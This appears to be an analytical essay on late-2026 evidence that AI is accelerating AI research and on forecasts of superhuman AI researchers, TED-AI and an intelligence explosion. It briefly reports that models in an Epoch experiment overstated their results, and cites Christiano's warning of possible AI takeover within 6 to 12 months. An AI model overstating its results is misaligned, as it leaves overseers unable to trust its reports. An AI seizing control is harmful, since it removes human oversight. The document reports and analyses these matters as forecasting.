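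That is a large gain between two models released the same year, and the measurement didn't rely on participants' impressions. If Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. But the study was a pilot with a single task, speeding up a script. AI should do best on this kind of work because each attempt gets an immediate score, which a researcher doesn't get when deciding which of five ideas deserves a month of computing time.

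### Evidence from other companies

The strongest support for METR's finding from outside Anthropic comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 the company published a record of its base models' pretraining loss on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a model and its training, would suggest a slowdown.

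A sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean sevenfold faster progress, since there is no known fixed rate for converting loss into useful ability. It also doesn't show what caused the faster fall. Still, it is evidence against the idea that the acceleration at Anthropic is an artifact of how one company builds its index. The result is a little surprising given the trade-offs that OpenAI's researchers reported. One way to reconcile the two is that something other than labour uplift, such as a few unusually good ideas or more experiments, caused much of the faster fall.

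Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had however scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

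Tadepalli adds that DeepMind's public models had caught up a good deal with those of OpenAI and Anthropic within six months. If AI's help now determined the pace of research, the companies with the best internal models should have been pulling ahead. This is a fair argument against a very large uplift but a weaker one against a moderate uplift, which Google could have offset with chips.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, soon sounded less sceptical. In an interview published on 29 November, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true if AI started to help much more in the weeks between them. AI may also have been helping all along while ideas got harder to find, which would have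 kept progress steady. But Kavukcuoglu gave no number, so his remark deserves less weight than the October measurement.

Tests of AI working alone also give reason for caution. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, and that both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew about the human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers hadn't been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

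People did a well-defined task 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with an older model, but Fable 5 discovered almost nothing when it had to find a new method by itself. This fits METR's account of Anthropic, in which AI speeds up research but cannot do the most important parts alone. It also makes a tenfold uplift harder to believe. By Amdahl's law, if engineering takes half of a researcher's time, automating it gives a labour uplift of at most 2, which would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

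Researchers can get past that limit by changing how they work. One of the Anthropic employees METR interviewed described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which succeed, so easier engineering partly removes the need to choose ideas carefully. But running ten experiments takes compute, and another employee said that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks.

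## Forecasts made after METR's report: will superhuman AI research arrive in 2027, and what follows it?

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts years earlier. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest on the team, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and his colleagues all thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed AI development a lot. The change was especially large for Lifland, whose August median for the Automated Coder was January 2030. A SAR is by definition also an Automated Coder, so his median for a SAR could not have been earlier than that.

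The forecasters wrote quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. METR's report influenced them more than any other evidence. They took from it that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, and then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | What it extends | SAR date |
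|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace at which AI gets better at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Employees' own reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The extra uplift that comes with each point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
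| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulation runs that match the acceleration so far | February 2027, or later with a second condition |

### The simple extrapolations

The research-taste method assumes that AI progress continues at its recent pace without speeding up further. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), which describes a variant of the AI Futures model, reports that the AI Futures model has AI's taste improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. For a rough calculation, suppose the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. If AI now progresses at twice the 2025 pace, its taste improves by one standard deviation every two months.

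| AI's taste in September 2026 | Matches the best researcher at the 2025 pace | At twice that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the median researcher's | September 2027 | March 2027 |
| One standard deviation lower | January 2028 | May 2027 |
| Two lower | May 2028 | July 2027 |
| Three lower | September 2028 | September 2027 |

METR's finding brought the dates forward so much, even without any further acceleration, because doubling the pace halves the wait from any starting point. Nobody has a good measurement of AI's research taste, so the method's starting point and its rate of three standard deviations a year are both largely guesses.

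Labour uplift gives the latest date, mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues suspect that a steady exponential is too conservative, but also that employees overstate their gains. If the true uplift is always half of what employees report, it reaches any given level only one doubling time later than the reported uplift does.

For the automation-levels method, the team used an Anthropic graph showing how the share of research tasks at different levels of automation has changed over time. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also extrapolated Anthropic's data. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

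Such results depend on the shape of the curve. Suppose AI's share of tasks rose from 30% to 70% in a year. From there, a straight line would reach 100% in nine months, but an S-shaped curve through the same two points would take 2.2 years to reach 99%. Also, an AI that does nearly all of a company's tasks may still do some of them worse than the best researchers, in which case it isn't a SAR.

The last of the simple methods starts from the observation that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index seems to raise uplift by a larger factor than the point before. For example, one point might once have raised uplift by 5% and a later one by 10%. Lifland and colleagues assume that this factor keeps rising at a constant rate. They get December 2027 if employees' reports of uplift are accurate, and July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. The second date is earlier because uplift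 must be growing faster if all of the speed-up appeared within twelve months. This method extrapolates the change in a growth rate, so small errors in the data can move the date a lot.

The team also cites a toy model by Davidson, which gives superintelligence in about a year and therefore a SAR sometime in 2027. But the model gives that result only if software alone can keep progress accelerating, which is one of the main points in dispute.

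Most of these dates fall in 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the methods rely on data from Anthropic and two use the same self-reports. If Anthropic's index overstates the company's recent progress, or its employees' estimates have become more exaggerated over time, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

### Filtering the model

The AI Futures Model runs many times with inputs drawn at random from a forecaster's ranges, so each run is one possible history of AI. Lifland and colleagues discarded the runs that didn't match what had happened by November 2026 and based their forecast on the rest, without changing the equations or the input ranges. This filtering is a simple way to apply Bayes' theorem, because inputs that made the observed outcome likely are kept more often and so have more weight in the forecast.

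In the runs where AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, the median SAR date was February 2027. This is earlier than the research-taste method's date, partly because AI usually had better taste in these runs. In the median case, its taste matched the median researcher's by September 2026. The full model also includes AI speeding up its own progress from then on, which the research-taste method leaves out.

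The team then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, and the dates became later. Comparing two invented runs that both reach a factor of 1.7 in November shows why.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Pace in May, compared with no AI | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Pace in November | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| Growth in AI's contribution over six months | From 0.1 to 0.7, or 7-fold | From 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold |
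| Time for AI's contribution to double | 2.1 months | 3.3 months |
| Further wait until the pace is 5 times | 5.4 months | 8.3 months |

In run B, AI helps more in May but its contribution grows more slowly afterward, so it takes longer to get from 1.7 to any higher level. The runs that matched only the November figure mostly resembled run A. Requiring 1.2 in May removed the runs like A and left slower ones. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much AI was helping six months earlier, which is even harder to establish than how much it helps now.

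Filtering can also keep runs that match the evidence for the wrong reason. In the surviving runs, AI has the taste of a median researcher, which accounts for the acceleration, but there are signs that its actual taste was worse. METR reported that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of model training and that none of the evaluations it designed were useful. If AI's taste was worse, something else, such as better coding, caused more of the acceleration, and February 2027 is too early.

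The team's own forecast is more cautious than February. They expect a SAR in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which they describe here as AI that can automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. They think no company is on track to align a SAR, meaning to make sure that it has the aims its developers intend, so they also want companies to pause or slow down, which would leave the forecast untested.

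### An outcome the model gave less than 4%

In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that better modelling and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident" in their forecasts. Yet even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November.

A miss like this should reduce our trust in the model as well as move its dates. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the model, under which the chance of such an acceleration was 4%, and 10% confident in a rival, under which it was 40%. Multiplying each confidence by the corresponding chance gives 3.6% for the model and 4% for the rival, so after seeing the acceleration, they should consider the rival slightly more likely to be right. Filtering can't make this correction because it only compares runs of the same model.

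It is less clear what the model got wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked at changes to its inputs and structure but reached no strong conclusions. If AI is closer to a SAR than they thought, all their dates should move earlier. But AI might instead be helping researchers more than expected at the same distance from a SAR, for example because automated coding is more useful than the model assumed, in which case the date of a SAR should move less.

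The measurement may also be too high. If AI caused 80% of the increase, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace implies that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24 to 2.6. If Tadepalli is right that AI's direct help to researchers accounts for only 44% of the increase, the central figure falls from 1.7 to about 1.4. The lower figure would be less unlikely under the August model, and filtering the model's runs on it would keep more of the slower ones.

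Other evidence had pointed towards slower progress. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July. The grades cover many kinds of prediction, so progress overall could be behind the scenario even though the November finding put AI's effect on research five months ahead of it.

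Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's report surprised so many people. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had given an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That estimate came too late for the August forecast, but anyone who believed it could have made part of the November update before METR's report came out.

### Shorter timelines and a stronger feedback loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's report moved him strongly towards expecting AI to do all of AI research sooner, because AI was already helping more than he had expected and was also improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress would keep accelerating after that point until it produced superintelligence.

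For progress to keep accelerating without more chips, AI's improvements have to pass through a loop with three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour. The extra labour raises total research effort, which also depends on computing power. The extra effort then produces more capable AI. We can describe the strength of each stage by how many doublings come out for each doubling that goes in, and progress accelerates if

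labour per unit of capability × effort per unit of labour × capability per unit of effort > 1

Davidson gives no figures for the stages, but invented ones show how they interact. With strengths of 1, 0.5 and 1.4, the product is 0.7 and progress slows down. If AI supplies more labour than expected and the first figure rises to 1.5, the product is 1.05 and progress accelerates. But if a shortage of chips later cuts the middle figure from 0.5 to 0.3, the product falls to 0.63. Strong evidence about one stage therefore isn't enough to show whether there will be an explosion.

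Davidson changed his mind most about how much labour more capable AI supplies. Anthropic's index had risen by about two years' worth of progress, and he would have expected such a large increase in labour to require much more.

Davidson changed his mind only slightly about how much that labour adds to research effort. In the first version of the post, on 12 November, he wrote that the doubling of progress ruled out the strong view that extra labour makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. Six days later he wrote only that the doubling counted against the most extreme form of this view. The more cautious wording is better, because Anthropic's researchers may also have had more chips for experiments.

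Even if labour did cause the doubling, a shortage of chips could cap the pace of progress at several times today's, and Davidson finds that kind of limit more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find fewer of them. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

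Finally, a given amount of research may now produce more progress, which could explain some of the acceleration in late 2025 and would also make the loop stronger. Davidson points out that someone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour needs another explanation for the faster progress, and this is one possible explanation. The revised post allows an exception if hiring or experiment compute grew much faster, which is close to the explanation Tadepalli offered a few days later. Someone who accepts Tadepalli's account can therefore leave their view of the loop mostly unchanged.

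Davidson concludes that whether an explosion happens "could still go either way", and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project seems to be. But in the first version he expected automated research to make progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerated further. If getting from a SAR to superintelligence would take six years at the old pace, it would then take two or three.

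### From superhuman researcher to superhuman everything

The forecast for TED-AI depends on it arriving very soon after a SAR. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of a SAR in 2027 and a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028. TED-AI is very unlikely to come first, because AI that beats the top experts at virtually everything should also beat them at AI research. The forecaster must therefore think that if a SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI has a 71% chance (50/70) of following by the end of the year. Someone who accepts the 70% but thinks TED-AI has only a 20% chance of following that quickly should give a 14% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

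Tadepalli argues that METR's report contains no evidence about this step. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as another milestone of AI research, so anything that speeds up AI research brings it nearer. People with long timelines usually reject this assumption because they expect a lack of data from other fields to hold AI back. Nothing METR found at Anthropic should change their minds. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear answers will hold AI back, but hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

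Slow feedback could make the data problem worse. An AI researcher can test a new training method in hours or days, while someone who chooses which products a company develops may wait years to learn whether the choice was good. The writer Tom Reed, whom ronbodkin quotes, argues that in most fields other than coding, the data needed for superintelligence will become available only once companies use AI throughout the economy. If so, a SAR's progress in those fields could depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI. The AI Futures Project's working definition of TED-AI allows an AI three months to prepare, so one that needed two years of experience on the job would not meet it.

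The reply is that a better researcher can find ways to learn from less data. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI because companies can use it to build better AI, and quotes a remark that intelligence is partly the ability to patch the ways in which you are not intelligent. People show that learning from little data is possible, since a good lawyer has read far less than a language model and has handled perhaps a few hundred cases. Making AI learn as efficiently as people do is an AI research problem, so a SAR should be good at solving it.

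This is a strong reply to the claim that there isn't enough data, but it is less convincing on slow feedback. To know whether a new method produces good business judgement, researchers have to test it on business decisions and wait for the results, however efficiently the AI learns. They could use old decisions whose outcomes are already known, though records often leave out much of what the people involved knew at the time. So a SAR might reach expert level quickly in fields with good records and more slowly elsewhere. TED-AI has to beat the experts at virtually everything, so it would arrive only once AI could beat them in the slower fields too.

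ronbodkin's model gives a rough idea of how much difficult feedback could matter within AI research itself. It divides research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large one, which a company can check by running the large experiment. The other is judging whether better scores reflect real value, which is much harder to check. ronbodkin keeps the AI Futures Project's three standard deviations a year for the skill that is easy to check and uses only half a standard deviation for the other.

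| Yearly improvement in judging real value, at the 2025 pace | Date of TED-AI |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | June 2027 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | February 2029 |

One slow skill therefore delays TED-AI by 20 months. The delay could be longer, because the figure of 0.5 is an assumption and the model doesn't seem to include a separate wait for data from other fields. But the result suggests that one can doubt an important part of the AI Futures forecast and still expect TED-AI before 2030. A much longer delay would probably require AI to depend on slow real-world experience in many fields and to find no good substitute for it.

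### What other forecasters expect

Several people gave their own views in November, but they were talking about different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, on a naive extrapolation in which acceleration compounds |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat less than a 50% chance in 2027 |
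| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | More than a 50% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About a 20% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Cotra gives the most dramatic date, but it is conditional. Simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the present speed-up helps Anthropic build AI that speeds up researchers still more, and so on. Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, but she also described this extrapolation as naive, so it is not necessarily what she expects to happen. Davidson's analysis leaves open whether the acceleration compounds in this way.

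Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave his figure of 6 to 12 months for AI taking control from people, which is a different event from AI reaching a given level of ability. AI might take over before it was better than people at everything, or become superintelligent without taking over. His figure is also a warning about what could happen, with no probability attached, so we can't compare it directly with the AI Futures forecast. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

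Mowshowitz is only a little less confident of a SAR in 2027 than the AI Futures Project is. Without a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" for both a SAR and TED-AI, and Tadepalli also treats a forecast of TED-AI as a forecast of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project uses the word for a further step beyond both, so "superintelligence in 2027" can mean any of the three, depending on the writer.

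In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He roughly agrees with the AI Futures Project about AI research but allows more time than it does for other fields.

Kokotajlo and Erdil answered the same question, which makes their disagreement easier to interpret. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that they agreed on more than he had expected and didn't consider the difference between their probabilities huge. Suppose someone thinks each of them is equally likely to be right and takes Kokotajlo's probability to be 50%, the lower limit of his figure. If there is no such explosion before 2029, the odds move to 1.6 to 1 in Erdil's favour (80% against 50%). If there is one, they move to 2.5 to 1 in Kokotajlo's favour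 (50% against 20%). Neither outcome would show conclusively who was right. Either would be more informative if Kokotajlo's figure were well above 50%, which it may be, since he expects superintelligence in 2027.

Although Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online store for video games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
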